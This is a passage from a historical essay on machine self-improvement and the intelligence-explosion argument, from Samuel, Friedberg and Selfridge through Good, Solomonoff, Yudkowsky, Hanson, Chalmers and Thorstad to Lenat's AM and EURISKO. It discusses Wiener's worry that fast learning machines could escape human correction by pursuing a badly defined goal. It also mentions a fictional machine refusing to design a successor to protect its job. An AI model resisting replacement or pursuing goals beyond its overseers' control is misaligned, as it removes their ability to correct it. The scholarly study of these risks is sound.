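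In the first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. It played extremely poorly at first, but by the end people described it as better than average. The learning was unstable, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. Samuel attributed part of the trouble to "misassignment of credit". Because the program ignored small values of delta, it credited positions that allowed a spectacular move and not the quieter positions that had prepared it. He had the program wait until delta was large enough and then credit the earlier position. He also made it replace features less often.

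With these and other changes, Alpha won 18 of the next 28 games, lost 4 and drew 6. The comparison with the first series is imperfect, because for part of the second series a programming error stopped Beta from receiving Alpha's formula, which probably made Beta easier to beat.

In 1959, Samuel claimed that a computer could learn to play checkers better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. His paper gives no scores from games between him and the program. The claim is plausible, but he admitted in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that he was not a very good player, so a program could play better than he did without playing well.

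Ren and colleagues classify Samuel's program as advanced learning, along with Turing's and Ashby's machines, although it also meets a literal definition of self-improvement, as the spam filter does. When its learning method needed improvement, Samuel had to diagnose the fault and rewrite the code.

### Matches against strong players

In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, and newspapers treated this as a victory over a master. IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes Nealey as the state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the country. But in an account reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook took the world title in 1994, says Nealey first won the state championship in 1966 and did not play in the premier events. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now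 calls Nealey a "self-described" master.

Chinook's analysis shows that the 1962 game was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he gave up the last man guarding his back row. The program later blundered, but Nealey missed the chance to draw. In a six-game rematch by post, Nealey won one game and drew the other five, and those draws are better evidence of the program's strength than the famous win.

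The program did worse against the best players. Samuel reported that the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four postal games against it in 1965 and drew one hurried game in person. Schaeffer writes that in 1966 the program lost four games each to Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury. As late as 1977, Samuel wrote in *The Duke vs Stanford Computer-to-Computer Checker Match* that neither his program nor a newer one from Duke University could beat the very best human players.

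By 1967 Samuel had improved the scoring formula considerably. A weighted sum gives a feature the same weight whatever the other features are, although control of the centre may matter more when the back row is safe. Samuel replaced the sum with "signature tables", which store a separate score for each combination of features. Five features with three possible values each, for example, have 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The program learned these scores from published games between masters, which was much faster than learning from its own games.

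He compared the two methods by calculating (L − H)/(L + H), where L is the number of available moves the program rated below the master's move and H is the number of others it rated as high or higher. A program that always rated the master's move above all others would score 1. After about 180,000 moves, the tables scored 0.48, while the weighted sum had levelled off at 0.26.

This was a large improvement, but the idea for the tables came from Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT. People had also worked out how to make the program's search more efficient. Samuel remarked that it would be nice to assign that task to the computer, but nobody had found a practical way. He wrote that getting the program to generate its own features seemed as far in the future as it had in 1959. Programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from self-play, eventually generated their own features, though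 people had written the training procedure.

### Friedberg's random programs

Friedberg ran his experiments in the summer of 1957 on an IBM 704, the same model Samuel used, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability*. *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, 1958) describes his attempt to make a machine learn tasks without being given a precise method. He simulated a very simple computer called Herman, whose program consisted of 64 instructions. Any string of 14 binary digits was a valid instruction, so a random change always produced one that Herman could carry out. There were 2⁸⁹⁶ possible programs, a number with 270 digits.

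A "teacher" routine supplied the input, ran the program and checked the output. In the simplest tasks, such as copying a digit from one memory location to another, the output was a single binary digit. A "learner" routine kept two candidate instructions for each of the 64 places in the program, one in use and one in reserve. Whenever the program gave the right answer, every instruction in use gained a point. After failures, the learner swapped in reserve instructions with better records. It also occasionally replaced an instruction with a random one.

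Herman made several hundred thousand errors before it succeeded at one of the simplest tasks. If a task had two such parts that each took 300,000 attempts alone, and both had to be correct at once, the pair would take about 90 billion attempts.

Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, compared Herman with blind chance in "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" (1961). He reported that Herman took about 1,000 times as long as it would have taken to write 64 random instructions, test them, and start again until a set worked.

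One reason is that small changes to code rarely make small changes to what the code does. Changing one instruction in a failing program usually makes no difference, because the computer never reaches that instruction or its result doesn't affect the output. When a change does matter, it often breaks whatever was working. Minsky called this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. Since most small changes have no effect, a search that relies on them can't tell which ones lead towards a working program, while a completely new random program at least tries something different. Samuel had less trouble with this, because a small change to a weight usually makes a small change to the scores.

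Herman's points were also a poor guide to which instructions to keep. If only three instructions produced a success, the other 61 received the same reward. Points can be useless even when every instruction matters. Suppose that instructions A and B work together, as do their alternatives A′ and B′, but either mixed pair fails. If the learner tries all four pairs equally often, each instruction succeeds half the time, so the points don't distinguish between them.

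In *A Learning Machine: Part II* (1959), Friedberg, Dunham and North changed the system, compared it with versions that did not score instructions, and concluded that the scores could help. Minsky disagreed. Even after the changes, and with some useful instructions supplied at the start, the machine still did slightly worse than chance. He thought the changes had mainly made the search more random, which brought its performance closer to chance. The comparison with the unscored versions may show that scoring helped this machine, but not that the machine was better than chance at finding programs.

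The 1959 paper also treated the automatic correction of faulty programs as a search problem. Dividing a problem into parts and dealing with them in order of difficulty improved the search. Minsky considered this a real success, and pointed out that it did not use the reward mechanism. The improvement came from keeping partial successes, as with Ashby's 1,000 wheels.

### Selfridge's Pandemonium

Samuel had found no way for a program to create new features. Oliver Selfridge, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, proposed one in "Pandemonium: A Paradigm for Learning", which he presented at a symposium in England in 1958. Pandemonium recognises patterns using parts that Selfridge called demons. Each computational demon looks for one feature in the input. Each cognitive demon represents one possible answer and adds up the features using its own weights. A decision demon picks the answer with the highest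 total.

The system learns at two levels. It makes small changes to the weights and keeps those that improve recognition. It can also judge a feature detector by the size of the weights that the cognitive demons give it:

worth of detector j = |w₁ⱼ| + |w₂ⱼ| + |w₃ⱼ| + …

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that answer i gives to detector j. Selfridge proposed removing detectors of little worth and making replacements from the useful ones. The program could copy a useful detector with random changes, or combine two into one that responds, for example, only when the features they detect are both present.

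Selfridge's first test problem was to use adjustable weights to tell dots from dashes in hand-keyed Morse code. In the 1958 paper, breeding new detectors was still only a proposal.

The proposal avoids some of Herman's problems. The system measures each detector's worth separately, and a useless new detector does little damage because the system can give it a weight near zero. However, two features might be informative only in combination, like the paired instructions in the example above. Each would then have a weight near zero, and the system might discard both before combining them.

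### The credit-assignment problem

In a 1961 paper, Minsky gave these difficulties a common name, the credit-assignment problem. A game of checkers has a clear result that depends on many decisions. Even when the program wins, some of its moves were probably bad, and the win does not show which. Turing had met the same problem with his P-type machine.

Minsky accepted that giving every decision an equal share of the credit and waiting for the differences to average out can work when the decisions are largely independent, as in some simple neural networks. But he argued that such systems can solve only simple problems. In a complex program, decisions depend on one another and form hierarchies, so he expected averaging to take impossibly long. He also did not expect rewarding single instructions to work well, because credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions, such as subroutines.

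His remedy was to get more information from each attempt. He endorsed AI pioneer Allen Newell's proposal to break a problem into subgoals and reward the methods that achieve each one. A teacher could also set problems in order of difficulty, so that each success depended on only a few new decisions. Samuel's delta similarly gave the program a signal during the game, not just at the end. It worked because Samuel had supplied a reasonable intermediate measure, the advantage in pieces. For most tasks, finding such a measure is a large part of the problem.

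Credit assignment is even harder for recursive self-improvement, because the benefit of a better learning rule appears only after the rule has made many changes to the weights, while the benefit of a better weight can appear within a few moves. No program of this period was built to improve its own learning rule.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

The success of game-playing programs led to a public disagreement in 1960 about whether people could keep control of machines that learn. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, which makes them effective and dangerous.

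Wiener's best argument is about speed. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built. But a machine can act much faster than people can work out what it is doing, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". If they cannot intervene in time, they need to be sure in advance that the machine's purpose is the one they really want. Wiener worried about a machine trained on war games. If its programmers defined victory badly, it might pursue a nominal victory that sacrificed everything they cared about, including their own survival.

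Samuel published a reply in September, with the word "refutation" in its title. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, and it has no will of its own. He argued that its apparent intentions are those of the programmer, or follow from them by rules that the programmer supplied. He expected self-improvement to go much further, with programs that would change their own rules, programs that would change how they changed those rules, and machines that would design better machines. But he insisted that a machine could do none of this until somebody had told it how.

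Samuel's own checkers program supported his argument. Every change it made followed from a procedure he had written. It took about 30 seconds to choose a move and could print its leading weights, and he could restore an earlier version by hand if the learning went wrong.

Samuel's claim resembles Ashby's argument that every self-changing machine obeys some rule that does not change. The claim seems correct, but it doesn't answer Wiener, whose argument about speed doesn't depend on the machine having a will. A person can write every rule in a program and still be unable to predict what it will do after thousands of adjustments. Samuel's example also supports Wiener, because with one sign reversed the program would have followed its instructions exactly and become steadily better at giving pieces away. In checkers someone would notice within a few games and correct the sign, but Wiener was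 concerned with cases where the first mistake might be irreversible.

Samuel had the stronger case about what machines could do in 1960. A machine that designed better machines would need instructions for finding improvements, and nobody yet knew how to instruct a program even to invent useful features for judging checkers positions.

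## The argument for an intelligence explosion, from 1951 on

In 1951 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the Second World War, reviewed a book on computers by the physicist Douglas Hartree. Hartree kept an open mind on whether machines would ever think for themselves. Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, answered that if future machines could, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, though less conveniently, because the difficulty was finding a suitable program. He added that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being his superior once it "could do its own programming".

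Good gave no argument for this in the review, but he singled out programming as the decisive skill, and programming is easier to test than general intelligence. Over the next 14 years he developed the remark into the argument that most later discussion starts from. By then the argument required a machine that was better than people at everything, rather than only at programming.

### From programming to an explosion

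In December 1958 Good lectured at IBM, where Samuel worked. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), defines learning in levels. An organisation with an aim learns if it changes its procedure in response to experience and the changes tend to improve the procedure. Good called the method for making these changes a procedure of type II. Type II learning improves that method, and the levels continue upwards. The idea is close to recursive self-improvement, but Good used it mainly for a conjecture about the layers of the human brain.

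The lecture ends by describing the intelligence explosion. Once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. Whether this led to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

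Good also expected the change to be abrupt. He thought no artificial brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size, so the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. He valued attempts to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers because they would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½, which put it between the early 1970s and the late 1980s.

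In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how engineers might build a machine that could design a better one. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could probably then match a human baby, and for a little more, the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He gave no reason to think that getting from a lizard to a baby was mainly a matter of money. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it probably did not.

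### The argument of 1965

Good put the argument into its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The passage is only a few lines long. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
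3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. The better machine can design a better one still, and so on, without the gains shrinking or slowing so much that the process stalls.
5. Nothing outside the design work, such as a shortage of equipment or a machine's unwillingness, holds the process up.

The conclusion is that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

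Good stated the first two premises outright and treated the third as obvious. The reasoning seems to be that if people could design this machine, and it designs machines better than people do, it should be able to design one better than itself. But computers come from large teams with factories and suppliers. A machine that outdoes each engineer individually might still not outdo all of them working together. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a higher standard, defining an intelligence explosion as leading to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole.

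Good's paper does not include the fourth premise. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design better machines. He touched on the fifth premise when he discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

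Good also answered an objection from the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

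### The machine Good had in mind

Most of the 1965 paper is about the brain. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be mostly a very large artificial neural network, with an ordinary computer attached for calculation. Millions of parts would work at the same time, and miniature radio transmitters might connect them. A teacher would educate the machine with rewards and punishments, much as Turing had trained his P-type machine.

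The network would work according to Good's "subassembly" theory, a modification of the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory of cell assemblies. In Hebb's theory, a thought or a familiar word corresponds to a large group of neurons that fire together for up to half a second. Good added that when fatigue breaks up such an assembly, smaller, more tightly connected groups stay active for longer, typically about ten seconds. These subassemblies, together with sensory input, determine which assembly fires next.

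Some people can recite hundreds of digits of π. They can't work out the next digit from the one they have just recited, because every digit occurs many times and has different successors. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the part they have memorised, the last six always determine the next one. On Good's theory, the assembly for each of those six digits has left behind a set of subassemblies. Each set has decayed by a different amount, and only the assembly for the correct next digit fits the combination.

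Learning would consist of small random changes to the connections. A connection that had just helped a neuron fire would have a small chance of strengthening by one step, and one that had gone unused for a while would have a small chance of weakening by one step. Good believed that a network like this could learn the meanings of words from experience, without its builders first solving the problems of semantics. That looks like a good guess today, since language models learn to use words without anyone writing down their meanings. Unlike Good's network, though, they have no subassemblies and learn mostly by predicting text.

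The theory is about memory and language, however, and does not explain how a machine would design a better machine. Good offered no blueprint, reported no experiment, and called the paper speculative. He nevertheless concluded that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

### How the speed of improvement depends on feedback

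The fourth premise is about rates of growth, so it is easier to discuss with an equation:

dI/dt = kIᵖ

I is the level of intelligence by some measure, and dI/dt is how fast it rises. The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes how much a rise in intelligence speeds up further rises. Each doubling of I takes 2¹⁻ᵖ times as long as the one before. The table starts from I = 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes four years.

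| p | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Time until I reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 8, 16, 32 | about 4,000 years |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | about 40 years |
| 2 | 4, 2, 1, ½ | just under 8 years |

Suppose machine intelligence, I, grows at a rate proportional to I^p. With p = 0, the rate is constant, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With p = 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. With p = 2, doubling I makes it grow four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four years, the next take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. I becomes infinite by a finite date whenever p is greater than 1, but not otherwise.

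An argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, shows where p = 2 might come from. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes it from a 1996 article. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and all the doublings fit into four years. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete, and Chalmers points out that faster machines need not be more intelligent.

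The value of p also depends on how I is measured. If I doubles every four years, its logarithm rises by a fixed amount every four years, so p is 1 when intelligence is measured by I and 0 when it is measured by the logarithm of I. Chalmers makes the same point about the whole argument, which can succeed for one measure of intelligence and fail for a rescaled version of it. A value of p is therefore useful only if I is tied to something that matters in itself, such as how many researchers' work a machine can do.

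### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, an American physicist by training who had taken part in the Dartmouth summer project of 1956, chose that measure. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out what would happen when machines joined the researchers who make computers cheaper. He let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, with c = 1 for the human community alone. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, with x = 1 at the start. He assumed that

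dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, the community grows by however many machine researchers the money buys. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. When c = 1, the price of computing halves every four years, the rate Solomonoff assumed for 1985, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives x in terms of c:

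x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

Putting this into the first equation gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

Once c is large, the c² term outweighs the rest and the community grows as in the p = 2 case. It reaches infinity at a finite time that Solomonoff called the "infinity point".

He roughly estimated that hardware with the computing power of a human brain might cost $10 million in 1985. At that price, 10,000 machines, about as many as there were computer scientists by his generous estimate, would cost $100 billion. If prices halved every four years, the machines would cost about $100 million after 40 years. Spending $10 million a year would then make R = 0.1, and the infinity point would be about 11 years away. With ten times the money the wait would be under five years, and with a tenth of the money about 21 years. The wait changes much less than the spending does because most of the growth comes from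 the feedback.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, remarking that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He claimed only that the community would probably grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. Even that claim depends heavily on the final year. With R = 0.1, the equation has the community doubling in about five years, growing tenfold in about ten, and reaching 100-fold only a year later. Computing would have to become about 100 times cheaper in that last year. Researchers may be able to think that fast, but someone would also have to build several generations of chip factories within the year.

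The calculation starts only when machines can do a researcher's work. Solomonoff thought this would first require a general theory of problem solving, which he expected to take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. He listed a machine that could usefully work on improving itself as a separate milestone and noted that nobody had reached it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods, and Douglas Lenat had not got his program EURISKO to devise good rules of thumb for itself.

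### Seed AI and the debate with Hanson

In 2001 Yudkowsky, who had helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence the year before, proposed a much lower starting point than Good's ultraintelligent machine. His "General Intelligence and Seed AI" describes a program that understands its own design well enough to improve it, even if it is poor at most other things. This seed AI would then become more capable by repeatedly improving itself. The skill that matters is programming, as it was for Good's threshold of 1951.

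Yudkowsky was optimistic mainly because a program can read its own source code and test changes on a copy of itself. People can't inspect or edit their own neurons, and evolution did not shape them to write software. A program's designers might also give it a built-in sense for code, which would do for programming what the visual cortex does for sight. But access to code is not enough by itself. Friedberg's learner could replace any instruction in Herman's program, and it did worse than chance.

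The institute never built a seed AI. It turned to studying how such a program could keep its original goals through many revisions. This work led to the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty in proving that a successor's reasoning is sound.

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the subject with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that one project, possibly a small one, might build a program that went from unimpressive to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours. He compared this jump to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. As long as each neutron led on average to less than one more, the reaction died away. When the average rose to 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes. He thought a small improvement in a program might similarly take it past the point where each gain in ability leads to more than one further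 gain of the same size.

Hanson replied that progress comes mostly from many small innovations by different groups, which copy, sell and trade what they find, so a leader seldom stays far ahead. He also thought that an AI would need a large stock of detailed knowledge more than a few deep insights into its architecture, and that no single project could gather that knowledge quickly. One of his examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse and much else in the 1960s. Engelbart planned for his team to use its tools to build better tools. The tools eventually spread across the world, but the team did not pull ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky answered that this was a weak form of feedback, because the tools did not change the engineers' brains, which did most of the work.

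I think Hanson was right about Engelbart's case and that it tells us rather little about programs that do the engineers' work as well.

 Engelbart's tools could speed up only part of what his team did, whereas a seed AI would by definition take over the designing too.

Hanson still thought the world economy might come to double in weeks or months once machines could replace most workers. He could accept all five of Good's premises for the AI industry as a whole while rejecting the third and fourth for any single machine working alone. Two measurements bear on this disagreement: how long rivals take to match an advance, and how much of a system's improvement comes from its own work rather than from ideas developed elsewhere.

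Yudkowsky returned to the fourth premise in "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013), which is about the returns a mind gets from using its abilities to improve itself. He drew part of his evidence from human evolution. Natural selection turned an ape-like ancestor into modern humans in a few million years, with brains only three or four times as large, and showed no sign of meeting steeply rising difficulty. This is some evidence that better brains are not prohibitively hard to find. However, selection for intelligence may have become stronger as language made intelligence more useful, which would hide a rise in difficulty. There is also a selection bias, which the paper discusses in its own section, because only a lineage in which the process had worked would be around to study it. And human ancestors did not design their descendants' brains, so their history provides little evidence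 about feedback. Yudkowsky called the subject an open problem.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to state the argument so that an opponent would have to say exactly what was wrong with it. He used "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The main step, from AI+ to AI++, rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on.

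A hundred such steps would multiply intelligence nearly 14,000 times. But Chalmers also considered a case in which a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, so that intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it started. This case contradicts Good's fourth premise, and Chalmers thought disputing the proportionality thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. When a journal later published replies from 27 authors, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on that thesis.

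The thesis could also fail if intelligence has an upper limit, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. Chalmers noted that the argument needs proportionality to hold only for one kind of system that people can build, and only for enough steps to reach AI++. The argument also does not require a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability would be enough, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. Other abilities, such as skill at science, would then grow explosively only to the extent that they rise along with programming ability.

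Chalmers set aside what he called defeaters, such as a nuclear war, a decision to stop, or a lack of motivation. This removes part of Good's fifth premise from the argument and makes the conclusion conditional on there being no defeaters. Proportionality does not determine how long each step takes. If every step took a year, 100 steps would take a century, so a rapid explosion also requires the steps to get shorter. Chalmers expected faster hardware to shorten them.

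He gives little direct evidence for proportionality. He suggested that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was relatively small, but made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers.

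### Limits and diminishing returns

Yampolskiy's 2015 survey lists reasons why self-improvement might have to stop. The laws of physics limit how fast any computer can run. Some problems also have a best possible solution. In checkers, for example, Schaeffer's group proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and no amount of intelligence can improve on perfect play. For other problems, computer scientists believe that the work needed for an exact answer grows so steeply with the size of the problem that even an extremely intelligent machine would have to settle for approximations.

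These limits count against an explosion that continues forever, but Good's conclusion does not require one. A machine could be far more capable than any person and still be well below the limits. An approximate answer is often nearly as useful as an exact one, and a small advantage can decide a contest. The relevant measurement is therefore the gap between the best current performance and the best possible performance on important tasks, such as designing chips or training programs. Nobody knows the best possible performance for most of these tasks.

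Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. He defines the explosion as growth by several orders of magnitude, which he considers so unusual that it needs very strong evidence. Two of his objections challenge the fourth premise directly. The first is that good ideas become harder to find. For each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, drug companies obtained more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Thorstad attributes this decline to the problem rather than the people working on it, so replacing them with machines would not remove the difficulty.

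Solomonoff's second equation implies that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress per year, and computer chips are a useful test of this. According to Bloom and colleagues (2020), whom Thorstad cites, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years, increasing about three-million-fold, but only because research effort grew by a factor of 18.

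One can add this to Solomonoff's model by dividing the right-hand side of his second equation by xᵇ, so that progress gets harder as computing gets cheaper. If transistor numbers stand in for x, b is about 0.19, because 3,000,000 to the power 0.19 is roughly 18. Solving the equations as before gives p = 2/(1 + b), or about 1.7 instead of 2. If the first doubling takes four years, all the doublings together would take just under 11 years instead of 8. To lower p to 1 and remove the infinity point, b would have to be 1, more than five times the value for chips.

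So diminishing returns of the size found in chip research would delay Solomonoff's explosion but not prevent it, because the research in the model produces more researchers, and their numbers grow faster than the difficulty does. Thorstad acknowledges that several defenders of an explosion build falling research productivity into their models, but he replies that even a modest decline becomes very large over many rounds of improvement. Whether it becomes large enough to prevent an explosion depends on b for AI research as a whole, including software, and the figure for chips may be a poor guide to that.

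For his other objection to the growth rate, Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling had improved only linearly while the computing power used had grown exponentially. This is good evidence against using transistor counts as a measure of intelligence, which would make computers 33 million times as intelligent in 2022 as in 1972.

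It is weaker evidence about intelligence itself, because of the problem with scales. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Under the standard formula, a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead should score about 100. A linear rise in ratings is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio. Neither scale measures how much better a machine has become at designing machines.

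Bottlenecks are a separate problem, and they count against Good's fifth premise. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process can never be more than ten times as fast. In AI research the slow part might be mining materials, building factories, generating electricity, or waiting for long experiments to finish. This kind of limit almost certainly applies to the extreme last year of Solomonoff's curve.

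A defender can answer that better software needs no new factories, and that researchers can redesign a process to rely less on its slow steps. Both points seem right, but a tenfold speed-up followed by a long wait for factories would be a much milder event than the one Good described. It would be useful to measure how much of the time between one AI system and its successor is spent on steps that more intelligence would not shorten. Most measurements of how much AI systems speed up their own developers' work date from 2025 and 2026.

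A series of swap tests would test the fourth premise directly. If each improver's advantage over the one before it kept shrinking, that would count against the proportionality thesis, at least for that kind of system. No one in this debate had such results.

### The people who argued and the people who built

This was partly because those who argued about the explosion and those who wrote self-modifying programs were mostly different people. In the notes to his 1962 essay, Good cited Friedberg's and Samuel's programs as examples of machines that learn from reward. He also recommended a survey by Minsky that included Friedberg's poor result, but he did not discuss what the two programs' results meant for his argument.

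Chalmers wrote in 2010 that academics had largely failed to appreciate Good's paper when it came out, and that most later discussion had taken place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute. He suspected that the idea's speculative flavour had put academics off.

Samuel was an exception, since he wrote a learning program and also predicted machines that would design better machines. Solomonoff was another, though his work was more theory than programming. He spent most of his career on the mathematics of how a machine could learn from its own problem solving. The clearest exception is Schmidhuber, who has predicted machines far more intelligent than people and, since 1987, has designed and run programs that change their own ways of learning. Chalmers gave Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as an example of a designed system that might improve itself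 starting from below human-level intelligence, and noted that nobody had yet implemented it.

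## Programs that rewrote their own rules of thumb, 1976–1990

Samuel's checkers program could only choose among features that he had written for it. In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford University, finished AM, a program that invented concepts in elementary mathematics and decided which of them to study further. Its successor, EURISKO, did the same with its own rules of thumb, making it the first program in this history to work on its own method of finding improvements.

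### From sets to prime numbers

AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as "set", "union" and "equality". Each concept was like a form with about 25 blanks, which Lenat calls facets in *AM* (1976). They included the concept's definition, examples, generalisations and worth (a numerical estimate of its value). Most facets were empty at the start. AM only filled in facets, but doing so sometimes produced a new concept with facets of its own.

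About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided the work, and Lenat wrote them by hand. One of them advised that if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a looser version of the test might be more interesting. The heuristics proposed tasks and gave reasons for them, and AM kept the tasks on a ranked list, the agenda. Apart from scaling, the ranking formula was

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2a + 0.3f + 0.5c)

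Each R is the rating of one reason for doing the task, and a, f and c are the worths of the action, the facet and the concept involved. Because the ratings are squared, five reasons rated 100 count for less than half as much as one reason rated 500. AM took the top task from the list, worked on it for up to about half a minute, and then went back for the next one.

AM's route to the prime numbers began with equality. It found so few examples of equal sets that it tried a looser test, whether two collections have the same length. It then replaced each collection with a standard one of the same length, in effect a number written in tally marks.

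AM arrived at multiplication by replacing every member of one collection with a whole copy of another and pooling the contents, so that collections of 3 and 4 members gave one of 12. One of its heuristics was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation, and applying this to multiplication led AM to the divisors of a number.

Another of AM's heuristics was to examine extreme cases, so the program looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers without divisors, and only the number 1 had a single divisor. It found 24 numbers with two divisors, such as 13, and 11 numbers with three, such as 49. All 11 were perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. According to AM's statistical test, this was very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the program raised the worth of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then typed in the usual name,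 primes.

AM went on to conjecture that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes. It also conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, known as Goldbach's conjecture, and labelled it "cute but useless". It had no way to prove either conjecture.

In a typical run, AM carried out about 200 tasks in an hour of computing time and ended with about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the new concepts were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were a waste of time. To test how much the numbers in the ranking mattered, he set the starting worth of every concept to 200. AM made largely the same major discoveries but took about three times as long over each. Choosing at random among the top 20 tasks slowed it by about the same factor. The ranking saved time, but the discoveries seem to have come from the heuristics.

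### Why AM ran dry

AM's runs ended when it filled the computer's memory, but the quality of its work had already begun to fall. Its concepts had changed while its heuristics had stayed almost the same. Lenat had attached each heuristic to a concept, and new concepts inherited the heuristics of the more general ones above them. He had attached 121 of the 250 heuristics to "any concept". AM therefore had general advice to apply to prime numbers, such as looking at extreme cases, but almost none about working with primes in particular. It never mastered remainders or the idea of "greater than", and its number theory got no further.

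Lenat explained that heuristics are often "merely compiled hindsight". For example, people learn what is worth doing with primes by working with them for a long time. The obvious next step was to have the program explore heuristics as another subject.

### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat recounts in *EURISKO* (1983) that getting a program to rewrite its own heuristics was much harder than he had expected. In his first attempts, each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, each a single block of code that was often more than a page long. Altering such a block almost always produced a useless rule. Friedberg had run into the same problem with Herman's instructions.

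Lenat remedied this by dividing each heuristic among dozens of small slots. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another a slower and more careful test, and others particular kinds of action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce sensible variants. EURISKO also defined new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

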